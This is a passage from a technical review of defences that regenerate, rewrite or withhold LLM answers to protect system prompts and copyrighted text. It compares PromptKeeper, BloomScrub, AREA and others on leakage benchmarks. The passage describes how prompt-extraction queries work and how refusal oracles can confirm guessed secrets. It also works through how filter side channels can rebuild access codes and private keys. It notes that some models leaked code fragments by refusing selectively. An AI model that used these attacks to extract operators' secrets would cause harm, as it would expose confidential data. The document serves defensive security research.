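6. If a long quote still remains, the application can return a fixed apology.

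(As printed, the algorithm makes one rewrite beyond the limit and then abstains without checking it. This wastes some computing time but errs on the safe side.)

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 28,000 *New York Times* articles so that it would leak, and in a separate experiment used 10,000 articles from a CNN and *Daily Mail* collection. They prompted the trained model with the first 200 tokens of an article, and an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the output. Both models used greedy decoding, so plain resampling would have reproduced the same quotes.

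Without protection, about 20% of the answers contained a quote longer than 100 characters. The table shows the results with BloomScrub at a threshold of 50 characters, including a version in which the rewriting model was not told which quote to change.

| Version | Answers with a quote over 50 characters (*Times* / CNN) | Answers with a quote over 100 characters (*Times* / CNN) |
|---|---|---|
| BloomScrub without abstention | 10.9% / 5.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
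| The same, without naming the quote | 16.8% / 12.1% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| BloomScrub with abstention | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues say that naming the quote is crucial. Doing so reduced the number of answers with quotes over 50 characters by about a third in one collection and by half in the other, but plain paraphrasing worked just as well for quotes over 100 characters. Many of the remaining quotes contained long names that are hard to paraphrase, such as the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

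The rewritten answers remained useful, and scores on separate questions about facts in the articles were almost the same with and without BloomScrub. But rewriting can introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, two rounds of rewriting turned a phrase about an Iraqi official's "chemical nickname" into a statement that he was a chemical engineer, and added invented reasons for the delay in his execution. The second version also began with a line identifying it as a paraphrase, which would reveal to an attacker that the application had replaced something.

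#### What the certificate covers

With abstention switched on, BloomScrub guarantees that no answer contains a verbatim quote longer than τ from the documents in the filter, because a Bloom filter never misses an item it contains. The guarantee holds regardless of how well the rewriting model performs or what the user asks.

It does not cover documents that the operator left out, quotes shorter than the threshold, or paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues say that copying without quoting remains an open problem. This limit is reasonable for copyright, because US law generally protects an author's wording and not the facts.

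The same design is poorly suited to protecting a confidential prompt, because BloomScrub instructs the rewriting model to preserve the draft's meaning, and with the email assistant the meaning is the secret. The rule "Keep every email under 100 words" has only 32 characters, so it would pass a 50-character threshold unchanged. With a lower threshold, a successful rewrite might still reveal the rule by saying that messages should stay below one hundred words. An answer consisting only of a 16-character access code would also pass, because the code is shorter than the fragments in the filter.

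An operator could instead instruct the rewriting model to delete the secret information. The model would then need to know which information is secret, and the application would need to check the result with a detector that recognises paraphrases. The guarantee would no longer apply, because it depends on exact matching.

### Generating without the secret

The application can also remove the secret from the context before it queries the model again. It could delete the system prompt or, as Jiang and colleagues do, replace it with their dummy prompt, which is written in the same language as the real one.

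To build the dummy, they first ask the target model to draft a system prompt for a general-purpose chatbot, so that the draft contains nothing beyond what the model already knows. Then they paraphrase the draft by hand until it is about as long as the real prompt. For a 60-word English prompt about business emails, the result might be 60 words of English about being helpful, accurate and polite. They know of no principled way to automate the length adjustment, but the operator only has to do it once for each system prompt. Matching the real prompt's form is meant to make the replacement harder to tell apart from an ordinary answer. The paper doesn't compare dummies that match the real prompt's length with ones that don't, so it is unclear how much matching the length helps.

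If p* is the dummy prompt and q the user's query, the replacement is

r* ← LM(p*, q),

where LM is the model, including its random draws. The real prompt p is not an input. If the operator wrote p* without reference to p, and neither the query nor the model carries information about p, then the text of r* is statistically independent of p. An attacker who reads the replacement learns nothing about the real prompt from its wording, in any language or encoding. Resampling, feedback and rewriting all lack this property, because each gives the model some or all of the secret. The independence applies only to the text of the replacement. The decision to send a replacement still depends on the real prompt.

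Matching the dummy prompt's length to the real prompt's makes the dummy depend slightly on the real one. A user could extract the dummy as easily as any other system prompt and use it to estimate the real prompt's length, though this would matter little to most operators.

The replacement can still contain the number 100 if the user typed it, for instance in a sentence they asked the model to repeat. This reveals nothing, because the number came from the user. But if the application checked the replacement again and blocked it for mentioning the limit, the block would hint to the user that 100 is the limit.

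#### When the secret is still within reach

The formula for the replacement answer takes only a prompt and a query. Real applications often give the model other inputs too, and changing the system prompt leaves those inputs in place.

The model usually receives the earlier turns of the conversation along with its prompt. Suppose a user asked for a 300-word email and received 98 words with an explanation that longer ones aren't possible. The detector missed that leak, so the explanation is now in the history, where a model with a dummy prompt can read and repeat it. The application could drop the history, but then the model couldn't handle a request such as "make the second paragraph friendlier". If the application stores everything it exchanges with the model, retry prompts and flagged drafts can also end up in the history.

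Retrieved documents and tool outputs cause the same problem. If the assistant has fetched another customer's record by mistake, the record stays in the context even when the application changes the system prompt. Removing the record fixes this, but the model may then say that no record exists or invent one. Tool outputs can also reveal the system prompt indirectly. For example, if the system prompt sets a 100-word limit, the assistant might pass that limit to a proofreading tool, and the tool's output might repeat it.

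If the model has memorised the protected text, changing the context doesn't remove it. BloomScrub's test models are an extreme case, because the researchers had trained them to memorise the articles. An operator who trains a model further on examples of its product's behaviour creates a smaller version of this problem, since the model may follow a word limit even when no prompt states it. In these cases, the application has to check the replacement or use a different model that wasn't trained on the text.

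The replacement may also keep part of the original draft. For applications that display an answer while the model is still writing it, Jiang and colleagues suggest stopping when the detector finds a leak and continuing from that point with the dummy prompt. The continuation builds on words the model wrote with the real prompt, so the replacement as a whole still depends on that prompt.

To get an independent replacement answer in a real application, the operator has to rebuild the whole context from material the user is allowed to see. The system prompt is the easiest part to replace because the operator knows exactly where it is.

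### Abstaining when the attempts run out

Any method that can fail repeatedly needs a stopping point. Otherwise, the application must either keep trying or release a draft that failed the check. It can stop by sending a fixed message such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", which contains nothing from the prompt, the documents or the model's memory, although an attacker can still see that the application refused.

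To eliminate quotes over 50 characters, BloomScrub had to withhold at least 10.9% of its answers on the *Times* articles and 5.6% on the CNN collection. Average relevance scores fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5 on the *Times* articles and from 3.3 to 3.1 on the CNN collection. The test requests were openings of articles that the model had memorised, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer refusals.

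If resampling or rewriting fails, an application could generate an answer with a dummy prompt, and refuse only when it cannot remove the secret from the context. This requires one more generation but gives a legitimate user some kind of answer.

### What guardrail software offers

Guardrail software, which developers add to an application to check a model's inputs and outputs, often has simpler ways to handle a failed check than regenerating the answer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two that alter the text. The software can block the content and show a preset message, or mask the sensitive parts with tags naming the type of information removed.

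LiteLLM is a program that passes an application's requests to models from many companies. According to LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder*, a developer can respond to a failed check by running another check, blocking the request, allowing it, or sending a custom response. The guide also describes retries, which rerun the same check in case of a temporary error and don't generate a new answer.

Guardrails AI, a software library for checking model outputs, has a wider range. Guardrails AI's *validator on fail actions* and its companion guides describe these actions:

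| Action | What happens after a failed check |
|---|---|
| Noop | The software returns the answer unchanged and logs the failure |
| Exception | The software raises an error |
| Refrain | The software returns nothing |
| Filter | In structured data, the software leaves out the failing field and keeps the rest |
| Fix | The software corrects the answer by a fixed rule |
| Reask | The software asks the model for an answer that passes |
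| Fix, then reask | The software applies the fixed rule, checks again, and asks the model only if the answer still fails |

"Noop" is useful for trying out a new detector, but the leak still reaches the user. "Fix" can redact the leak. In an example from Guardrails AI's *use on fail actions*, it replaces a person's name and email address with placeholders.

"Reask" is the retry with feedback. According to the same guide, the software computes the new prompt from the validators, which are the checks a developer has installed. If a validator for secrets quotes the matched text in its error message, the secret could end up in the next request, so it is safer to leave that text out. None of the actions in the table changes the system prompt before asking again, but Guardrails AI lets developers write their own actions, so an operator who wants a dummy prompt could add it that way.

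## How much protection has regeneration given in experiments?

Tests of how well PromptKeeper protects system prompts have given conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues, who designed it, found that attackers learned almost nothing by asking Llama 3.1 8B for its prompt. Yang and colleagues ran the official code on the same model in 2026, and the model leaked about as much as it did with simple changes to the prompt's wording. They also found that PromptKeeper made answers to harmless questions much worse.

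### The original test

Jiang and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and set PromptKeeper's target miss rate at 5%. Their main set of secrets was 79 real English system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store.

They ran two attacks. The first used 16 queries that asked for the prompt more or less openly, by telling the model to repeat, spell-check, summarise or translate its instructions. The attacker treated each response as a guess at the prompt.

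The second attack, output2prompt, uses only questions that an ordinary customer might ask. The attacker asks the assistant to describe itself, suggest questions, suggest uses and compare itself with ChatGPT, and requests 16 short items each time. A separate model, trained to reconstruct prompts, then produces its best guess at the prompt from the 64 items.

Three metrics compare each guess with the true prompt:

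- **Cosine similarity** compares the meaning of the two texts through their embeddings. Jiang and colleagues multiply it by 100.
- **BLEU**, which researchers developed to grade machine translation, measures how many short runs of words the guess shares with the prompt, usually runs of one to four words.
- **Token F1** ignores word order. If P is the share of the guess's tokens that appear in the prompt, and R is the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the guess, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

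Suppose the prompt is "Keep every email under 100 words" and the guess is "Keep emails under 100 words". Counting whole words as tokens, four of the guess's five words match four of the prompt's six, so F1 is about 73 out of 100. BLEU would be close to zero, because the two share no run longer than three words. All three metrics suit long prompts better than single facts. A long answer that revealed only the number 100 would hardly change any of the scores.

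### Queries that ask for the prompt

The table shows the average results for Llama with the 16 extraction queries. Lower numbers mean less leakage.

| Protection | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 31.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-3.5 rewrites suspicious queries | 89.3 | 23.0 | 48.8 |
| An instruction not to disclose the prompt | 90.0 | 31.9 | 55.6 |
| Regeneration triggered by embedding similarity | 78.7 | 8.1 | 25.7 |
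| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 | 0.3 | 12.6 |

The last row shows what an attacker scores when there is nothing to leak. A cosine similarity of about 73 therefore means no leakage, and the useful part of the scale runs from there to about 91. Regeneration triggered by embedding similarity removed roughly 70% of that difference, and PromptKeeper removed all of it. Both methods generate the replacement without the real prompt, so PromptKeeper's advantage must come mainly from its detector. On Mistral, PromptKeeper scored 74.0, compared with 73.5 for no prompt.

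These averages probably include a few serious leaks. PromptKeeper's BLEU scores on Llama had a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 4.9. Since BLEU can't fall below zero, some answers must have scored far above the mean. If about 3% of the leaking drafts had passed unchanged, they would have raised the average by about 0.9, which is the difference between the average scores with PromptKeeper and with no prompt. That 3% is close to the 5% miss rate that Jiang and colleagues chose, although other patterns could produce the same average.

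(The paper labels its spreads as standard errors of the mean. They must be standard deviations. A standard error of 27.1 over 79 prompts, as the paper gives for undefended BLEU, would require a standard deviation of about 240 on a scale that stops at 100.)

### Ordinary questions

PromptKeeper gave weaker protection against output2prompt.

| Protection | Llama, cosine | Llama, BLEU | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, BLEU |
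|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 5.4 | 91.5 | 8.0 |
| Regeneration triggered by embedding similarity | 89.1 | 5.0 | 89.7 | 6.4 |
| PromptKeeper | 85.0 | 2.4 | 86.8 | 5.3 |
| No system prompt at all | 83.0 | 1.9 | 83.5 | 1.8 |

The cosine score with no prompt is higher here, presumably because the attacker's model always writes something in the style of a system prompt.

PromptKeeper's worst result is Mistral's BLEU score. Access to the prompt raised the attacker's score by 6.2 points, and PromptKeeper removed only 2.7 of them, or 44%. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite suspicious queries also brought the score down to 5.3. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 prompts written by GPT-3.5 and 151 from a public list called Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. PromptKeeper did better in the other five combinations of model and prompt set, removing 85% to 89% of the BLEU points that the prompt had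 added.

Some leakage remains because an answer can pass the check and still depend on the prompt. Suppose a customer asks the email assistant for 16 ways to use it. A useful answer will mention declining invitations, chasing late payments and thanking clients. The detector looks for text that is almost as predictable as a copy, so a newly written list passes, but it still reveals that the prompt is about business emails. Answers to the other three questions might reveal the assistant's tone and what it refuses to do, and the attacker's model can combine these clues.

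The detector's calibration may make this attack easier. The clean answers used for calibration are example questions that the model could help with, and one of output2prompt's four questions asks for nearly the same thing. An answer that draws on the prompt may therefore be about as predictable as the clean ones, and so pass the detector.

A stricter cutoff would catch more of these answers. But the prompt has its intended effect in these same answers, so an operator who replaced all of them would have little reason to keep the prompt.

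### The LeakBench retest

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench, with 50 system prompts from public collections. For each model, they assembled 200 extraction queries from online security communities, earlier research and PLeak, a method that searches automatically for effective wording. They also wrote about 100 harmless queries for each prompt that fit the assistant's intended task. They tested Llama 2 7B as well as the two models from the original study.

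For each extraction query, GPT-4.1 compared the response with the true prompt and scored the leakage from 1 to 10. For harmless queries, it used the same range to score how useful the answers were, including how well they followed the system prompt.

The table gives both scores for PromptKeeper and seven alternatives. Four of the alternatives change the wording of the prompt, for instance by adding a decoy prompt or random words, and the table shows their results as a range. Two others, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the prompt's text with learned numbers. The seventh, AREA, is Yang and colleagues' own defence.

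| Defence | Leakage (Llama 2 / Llama 3.1 / Mistral) | Usefulness (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the prompt's wording | 5.37–6.08 / 5.63–7.09 / 5.25–6.39 | 7.11–7.63 / 7.13–7.59 / 6.00–7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 5.85 / 2.53 | 3.99 / 5.57 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 1.12 / not tested | 4.34 / 5.34 / not tested |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 1.11 / 1.95 | 3.98 / 4.36 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 1.40 / 2.06 | 6.53 / 7.13 / 6.27 |

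PromptKeeper leaked far less than the defences based on changes in wording on Llama 2 and Mistral, but not on Llama 3.1. There, its score of 5.85 was slightly worse than that of the best of these defences, which puts a long run of meaningless text before the prompt. Yang and colleagues write that PromptKeeper lowers leakage compared with these defences, but their Llama 3.1 results hardly support that. Their comparison doesn't include an unprotected model, so it doesn't show how much PromptKeeper reduced leakage overall.

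### The cost of false alarms

PromptKeeper also made the answers a good deal less useful on all three models. A second score, which measures how closely the answers matched those of the undefended application, averaged about 6.9 with the changes in wording but was between 4.7 and 5.8 with PromptKeeper.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to frequent false alarms on open-ended questions. They don't report how many harmless answers the detector flagged, but the usefulness scores allow a rough estimate.

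On Llama 2, the four changes in wording averaged 7.3 for usefulness, and PromptKeeper scored 4.0. If the answers PromptKeeper left alone kept the 7.3 average and every replacement got the lowest possible mark, 1, then PromptKeeper must have replaced about 53% of the harmless answers. The same calculation gives 28% for Llama 3.1 and 36% for Mistral. Generic replacements would presumably score above 1, so the true shares are probably higher.

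Jiang and colleagues reported much better results for usefulness in the original study, possibly because they tested something else. They had GPT-4 write questions that the model would answer wrongly without its system prompt, then grade how well the answers followed that prompt. In their published example, the assistant writes articles for websites, and all 16 questions ask for something outside that job, such as a recipe, a logo or legal advice. The grade therefore depends largely on whether the assistant stays within its role. LeakBench's harmless questions test whether it does its job well, which matters more to most customers.

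### Why the leakage results differ

False alarms don't explain the Llama 3.1 result, because they make harmless answers worse but don't let leaks through. Yang and colleagues give no separate reason for the 5.85, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the two papers.

The prompts are an unlikely cause. LeakBench takes some of its prompts from the Awesome ChatGPT Prompts list, and Jiang and colleagues had already tested PromptKeeper on Llama 3.1 with prompts from that list and got good results. Its cosine similarity was 74.7, compared with 73.7 for no prompt.

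**The metrics** probably aren't the cause either. GPT-4.1 may credit a loose paraphrase that BLEU would miss, but Yang and colleagues also measured similarity with embeddings. On that measure, PromptKeeper scored 0.57 on Llama 3.1, close to the 0.61 of the best change in wording, and 0.36 and 0.31 on the other two models.

The attacks may explain part of the difference. LeakBench has 200 queries per model, and they are more varied than the original 16, which mostly produce copies or translations, the kinds of leak the detector was designed to catch. A query that makes the model describe its prompt in new words would produce less predictable text, which is more likely to pass the detector. Automatically optimised wording is a less likely explanation, since Nayan and colleagues also attacked PromptKeeper with PLeak, on four other open models, and obtained almost no exact copies.

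Of the three models, Llama 3.1 had both the most leakage and the smallest loss of usefulness under PromptKeeper. The detector's calibration seems the most likely cause. A badly placed cutoff could make the detector flag too few drafts, whether or not they contained leaks, which would explain both results. The cutoff depends on the operator's sample leaks, which may not resemble real ones. If the samples were more predictable than real leaks, the cutoff would be too high and the detector would miss real leaks.

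Sampling settings could have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues sampled tokens at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while Yang and colleagues appear to have used each model's default settings. A lower temperature favours likely tokens and makes all text more predictable, so a detector calibrated at one temperature may misclassify drafts written at another. Lowering the temperature would, by itself, tend to produce too many alarms rather than too few.

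Neither paper reports how many leaking and clean drafts the detector flagged. Without those counts, it is hard to tell whether PromptKeeper has a basic weakness on Llama 3.1 or whether the retest used a poorly calibrated copy. Poor calibration would still be a concern for operators, because Yang and colleagues used the official code with its default settings, as most operators would.

### Defences that change the prompt itself

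In the retest, PromptObfuscation and SysVec leaked less than PromptKeeper on every model where Yang and colleagues tried them, with a similar loss of usefulness. Both remove the readable prompt from the model's input.

PromptObfuscation replaces the prompt with a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors like those the model normally computes from words. An optimisation program adjusts the vectors until the model behaves much as it did with the original text. SysVec also replaces the prompt with vectors, but adds them inside the model's intermediate layers. An attacker can still ask the model to repeat its instructions, but the model no longer has them as text to copy.

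These methods instead lose usefulness because the program learns the prompt's effects from a limited set of example questions. If none of the examples involves emails in French, for instance, the learned vectors may not preserve a rule about them. With PromptKeeper, by contrast, answers that aren't flagged as leaks still follow the full prompt.

AREA keeps the original prompt and adds an instruction against disclosure, followed by a soft prompt of eight vectors that make the model pay more attention to that instruction. In the retest, AREA kept most of the usefulness and leaked less than PromptKeeper on all three models. But its designers also built the benchmark, and they trained AREA to refuse extraction queries while using PromptKeeper unmodified. AREA also leaves the readable prompt in the context, so it can't guarantee secrecy. In a deliberately harsh test, Yang and colleagues selected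 the attack queries whose answers came closest to the true prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. The similarity between AREA's answers and the prompt rose to about 0.67.

Yang and colleagues combine leakage and usefulness into one score from 0 to 1, the harmonic mean of the two after rescaling, so a defence must do well on both to score highly. They don't publish this score for PromptKeeper, but their formula and data give 0.50 on Llama 2, 0.48 on Llama 3.1 and 0.52 on Mistral. A plain instruction against disclosure scored 0.55, 0.49 and 0.51, and AREA scored 0.67, 0.77 and 0.67. By this measure, PromptKeeper did about as well as the plain instruction. However, the formula weights leakage and usefulness equally, and an operator with a valuable prompt might accept worse answers in return for less leakage.

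### Computing costs

PromptKeeper adds almost no computation to a draft that passes, but a flagged draft requires a second answer. If the application flags a share f of its drafts and both answers are about the same length, it generates 1 + f answers per request on average. With the 53% estimate for Llama 2, that is about one and a half times the normal computation. Customers whose drafts are flagged also wait about twice as long and then receive a generic answer.

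The learned defences shift the extra computation to before launch. Yang and colleagues measured the time to prepare one system prompt on a single Nvidia H200 AI processor. PromptObfuscation took 31 to 39 minutes, SysVec 12 to 30, and AREA about 9. The operator needs access to the model's internals and has to repeat this preparation after each edit to the prompt. PromptKeeper needs new reference samples after each edit, but at run time it needs only the token probabilities.

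### Larger and commercial models

All this evidence about PromptKeeper comes from small open models. Jiang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters because they had limited computing power and money, and they expect their method to work on larger ones. The version of their paper they published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 still doesn't test this. Yang and colleagues tested AREA, PromptObfuscation and SysVec on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test PromptKeeper.

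The 2026 tests on commercial models don't cover regeneration either. Deep and colleagues tested an output filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the filter blocked flagged answers without replacing them. They also attacked three commercial models that had only their built-in protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within 100 attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually revealed all three too, but reached its highest leakage score only after about 3,000 attacks.

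*Just Ask* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast that tested only protective instructions. Without them, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the true prompt. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced this by 6.0%, and a detailed description of known attacks reduced it by 18.4%, to 0.587. With Claude, the simple instruction slightly increased the similarity, from 0.600 to 0.616.

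These results suggest that larger models still need protection, but they don't show how well regeneration would work. A more capable model is better at leaking its prompt in a disguised form when an attacker asks for one, but it may also refuse more often, as some of the newest models did in the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues. If a model seldom leaks, most flagged drafts would be harmless, and customers would receive generic replacements with little gain in secrecy.

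## What does the act of replacing an answer reveal?

The application replaces a draft only if the detector flags it, and whether the detector flags it depends on the secret. An attacker who can tell that the application has replaced a draft therefore learns something about the secret, even if the replacement is harmless.

### How a refusal confirms a guess

Suppose the email assistant returns an empty reply whenever a draft contains protected content. An attacker can guess a word limit and ask the model to repeat a sentence that states it. The guess was probably right if the reply is empty and probably wrong if the model repeats the sentence. The application has become an oracle, a system whose visible behaviour an attacker can use to check whether a guess is correct.

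Jiang and colleagues trace this mistake to content safety, where operators commonly refuse when they detect a risk. If a model drafts instructions for making a weapon, a refusal is enough, because it doesn't matter if the user knows why the system refused. But a secret is protected only if the final answer looks the same whether or not the draft leaked it.

A version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing when it flagged a draft roughly revealed a hidden word limit. In a test, the assistant was asked to repeat sentences that named different limits between 20 and 200 words. It repeated the sentence when the number was far from the true limit of 100 and returned nothing when the number was close. This happened at every detector setting tested. With the normal version, which regenerates the response with the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated every sentence, including those close to 100.

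The demonstration used one prompt, one secret and a request to repeat a sentence, which a model can do equally well with the dummy prompt or the real one. Regeneration removed the difference between a repeated sentence and an empty reply, but the test doesn't show what happens when the correct answer depends on the real prompt.

### Counting the information in bits

A yes-or-no signal gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The word limit can be any of the 181 whole numbers from 20 to 200, so identifying it takes log₂ 181 ≈ 7.5 bits. Eight reliable answers would therefore be enough if each one split the remaining values as evenly as possible.

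An ideal question is equally likely to be answered yes or no, such as whether the limit is above 110. Testing one number at a time is much less efficient. The first guess has a 1 in 181 chance of being right and yields only about 0.05 bits on average, so the attacker would need about 90 guesses. The demonstration falls in between, because numbers close to 100 also produced empty replies. If the empty replies covered a range at least ten numbers wide, the attacker could find it with 19 guesses spaced ten apart.

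An attacker may also be able to ask the efficient kind of question. In *Block Means Yes*, presented at the security conference DEF CON 34, Suto argues that each decision to block or allow an answer can reveal one bit about any property of the secret that the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker could tell the model to write something the detector is sure to block if the limit is above 110, and to write a greeting otherwise. The detector doesn't need access to the secret because the model does the comparison, but the attack works only if the model follows the conditional instruction. Suto likens this to a padding oracle attack, in which a server's reactions to malformed encrypted messages let an attacker decrypt text without the key.

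A random 16-character code of letters and digits is much harder to guess. Each character has 62 possible values, so the code holds 16 × log₂ 62 ≈ 95 bits. An oracle that reacts only to the complete code is useless to an attacker because there are far too many codes to try.

An oracle that reacts to fragments is far more useful to an attacker. There are 62³ = 238,328 possible three-character fragments, and the code contains 14 of them. If the attacker tested 25 fragments in each message and the oracle never made a mistake, the first hit would come after about 640 messages on average. Each further character has only 62 candidates, and the attacker could identify the right one in at most six messages by halving the candidates each time. Recovering the rest of the code would therefore take fewer than a hundred more messages. A detector that flags partial matches catches more leaks, but it also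 gives the attacker more information if the application visibly refuses.

Detection errors make the signal less informative. In the invented example earlier, the detector misses 5% of leaks and flags 20% of clean drafts. If those rates applied to repeated sentences, an empty reply would raise the probability that a single guess is correct from about 0.6% to 2.6%. But the false alarms that weaken the signal also spoil answers for ordinary customers.

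### Models that refuse selectively

A model can behave like an oracle even without a detector. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat a list of 25 random three-character strings. In a second version, they added the first three characters of the secret code to the list, and in a third, they changed the capital letter in that fragment to lower case. They sent each version to each model 20 times.

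| Model | Refusals, random strings only | Refusals, real fragment added | Refusals, lower-case fragment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

MiMo sometimes repeated the list without the fragment and explained that the missing item overlapped with confidential information. This confirmed the attacker's guess outright, despite an instruction in the system prompt not to confirm or deny guesses. DeepSeek refused without giving a reason.

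The samples are small, but the main differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If the real fragment had no effect on MiMo, all eight refusals would fall under the same condition in only about one in 300 experiments. The three refusals for the lower-case fragment are much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The researchers tested only one fragment of one code and describe the result as a single observed case that needs further study.

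Nobody has used this behaviour to extract a whole secret. The audit tried this and related methods in 342 conversations with 12 models, and no model revealed its full code. MiMo resisted every direct attempt to extract its code and revealed part of it only through its reluctance to disclose it.

A detector placed after MiMo would probably let these refusals through, because they contain no part of the code. If the detector flagged them, regenerating them with a dummy prompt could help, since a model that had never received the code would have no reason to leave out the fragment.

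### Filters that reveal training data

Filters that block memorised text can reveal what was in a model's training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied filters that check every short run of tokens against the training data while the model is writing. If the next token would complete a match, the filter replaces it with the most likely token that doesn't, so the user sees different text but no refusal.

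If a filtered model produces a run of tokens, that run cannot be in the filter's copy of the training data. It is harder to show that a passage is in that copy, because the model may have been unlikely to write the passage even without the filter. The researchers therefore repeated the passage many times in the request, so that an unfiltered model would almost certainly continue it. If the model still wrote something else, the filter had probably intervened.

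They used the method on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter that users can switch on or off. They tested whether Copilot, with the filter on, could reproduce code added to a popular project on different dates. It could reproduce all the code added after October 2021, so none of that code was in the filter's data. They concluded that GitHub had last collected its training data in that month, which matched the known cut-off for other OpenAI models of the time. The results for older code had some errors, probably because Copilot's filter also blocks approximate matches.

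A second experiment simulated a filter on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models. The filter's data included 1,000 private keys of the kind programmers use to log in to remote computers, but the models were not trained on them. Starting from the standard header of a key file, the attack tested possible next tokens one by one and used the filter's reactions to choose among them. It recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average. All the information about the keys therefore came from the filter.

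This attack succeeded even though the filter replaced text instead of refusing, because the attacker knew what the model should have written and could see that it had written something else. BloomScrub, the rewriting system described earlier, could reveal its list of protected documents in a similar way. An attacker would supply a long passage, ask for an exact copy, and check whether the answer differed from the passage.

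A filter can also undermine privacy protections that the operator built into the model. Training with differential privacy, for example, limits how much any single record can affect the model. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't cover the filter, because the filter compares text with the records themselves.

Filters that pool information from many customers can also reveal one customer's queries to another. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers that stored a fingerprint of every user's query and rejected close repeats. By uploading 2,000 images, they identified without error the 1,000 that someone had already submitted. An operator who extended a session monitor such as AdvGuard to compare queries across accounts would have to prevent customers from learning about one another's queries in a similar way.

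### Can a user recognise a replacement?

Jiang and colleagues say that a response generated with the dummy prompt is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. This cannot be true for every question if the real prompt has any useful effect.

An ordinary answer to a question q comes from LM(p, q), the model with the real prompt p, after the detector has removed the drafts it flags as leaks. A replacement comes from LM(p*, q), where p* is the dummy prompt. A user who knows how the product normally behaves can tell the two apart unless both processes produce the same answers with the same probabilities. If they did so for every question, p would have no effect on the answers that pass the detector, and the operator could delete the real prompt.

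The two kinds of answer may still be alike for many requests, such as repeating a sentence or naming the capital of France. But the attacker chooses the requests and will prefer those whose answers depend on the real prompt.

Suppose the email assistant has an instruction to decline anything unrelated to email, so it normally refuses a request for a cake recipe. If the detector wrongly flags that refusal as a leak, regenerating the answer with the dummy prompt may produce a recipe. A user who has seen a few normal answers could easily notice the change. The drop in answer quality under PromptKeeper in the LeakBench tests suggests that replacements can differ noticeably from ordinary answers. A delay or partly displayed text could also reveal the replacement.

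Replacement answers can still differ from the assistant's usual ones when the dummy prompt matches the real prompt's length and language. The operator could make them more convincing by writing a dummy that keeps the assistant's name, tone and subject but leaves out the word limit. The replacements would reveal everything the dummy had in common with the real prompt, so the operator would first have to decide which parts of the prompt are secret.

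Replacements can also contradict each other. When a user asks about email length, the model with the dummy prompt has no rule to follow, so it may answer "any length" the first time and "usually 200 to 300 words" the second. Answers based on a real rule tend to agree, and Yang and colleagues used this agreement to identify genuine prompts in their survey. An attacker could use the same method to identify replacements. Saving the first replacement and reusing it would prevent contradictions when the question is repeated exactly, but not when it is reworded.

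A replaced answer is even harder to disguise when the request is conditional, like those Suto describes. In the earlier example, the attacker gets the greeting if the limit is 110 or below. Otherwise, the detector flags the draft and the application asks the model again with the dummy prompt. The dummy prompt contains no limit to compare with 110, so the model may say so or ask what the user means. Unless it sends the same greeting, the attacker learns whether the limit is above 110.

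### A test for indistinguishability

The main text of Jiang and colleagues' paper supports the claim with the word-limit demonstration, which checks only whether the assistant repeats a sentence. A more direct test would measure how well people or programs could tell original answers from replaced ones in a mixed set.

Privacy researchers already run tests of this kind on other systems. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) compares a training procedure with a simulator that imitates its output without access to the protected information. The definition it tests is written

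M(D) ≈_(ε,δ) Sim(D′, x),

where M(D) is the output of the real procedure on the data D, and Sim produces the imitation from D′ and x, without seeing the protected attributes. The numbers ε and δ set how different the two may be. For any rule that tries to identify real outputs,

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ,

and the same must hold with the two outputs exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, no rule does better than guessing.

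To apply this to regeneration, a researcher could send each question to the application many times and record which answers the application replaced. For questions that produced both original and replacement answers, a tester without access to the records would try to pick out the replacements. Suppose the tester correctly identified 60% of the replacements and wrongly picked out 10% of the originals. With δ = 0, ε would have to be at least ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 1.8, so the two kinds of answer would be far from indistinguishable. If the tester guessed right 55% of the time on an even mixture, the researcher would need roughly 800 answers to reliably distinguish that result from chance.

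A second experiment would test whether the differences reveal the secret. The researcher would set up two copies of the assistant, one with a 100-word limit and one with a 120-word limit. The tester would question one copy, without being told which, and guess its limit. Some of the tester's success would come from the lengths of ordinary emails, which regeneration is not meant to hide. Repeating the experiment with the detector switched off for harmless requests, or with those requests excluded, would help separate the effect of email length from the effect of replacing answers.

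In both experiments, the testers should know the product, choose their own questions and see whole conversations. If they succeed, the claim is false for that application, but a failure wouldn't prove it true because a better tester might still succeed.

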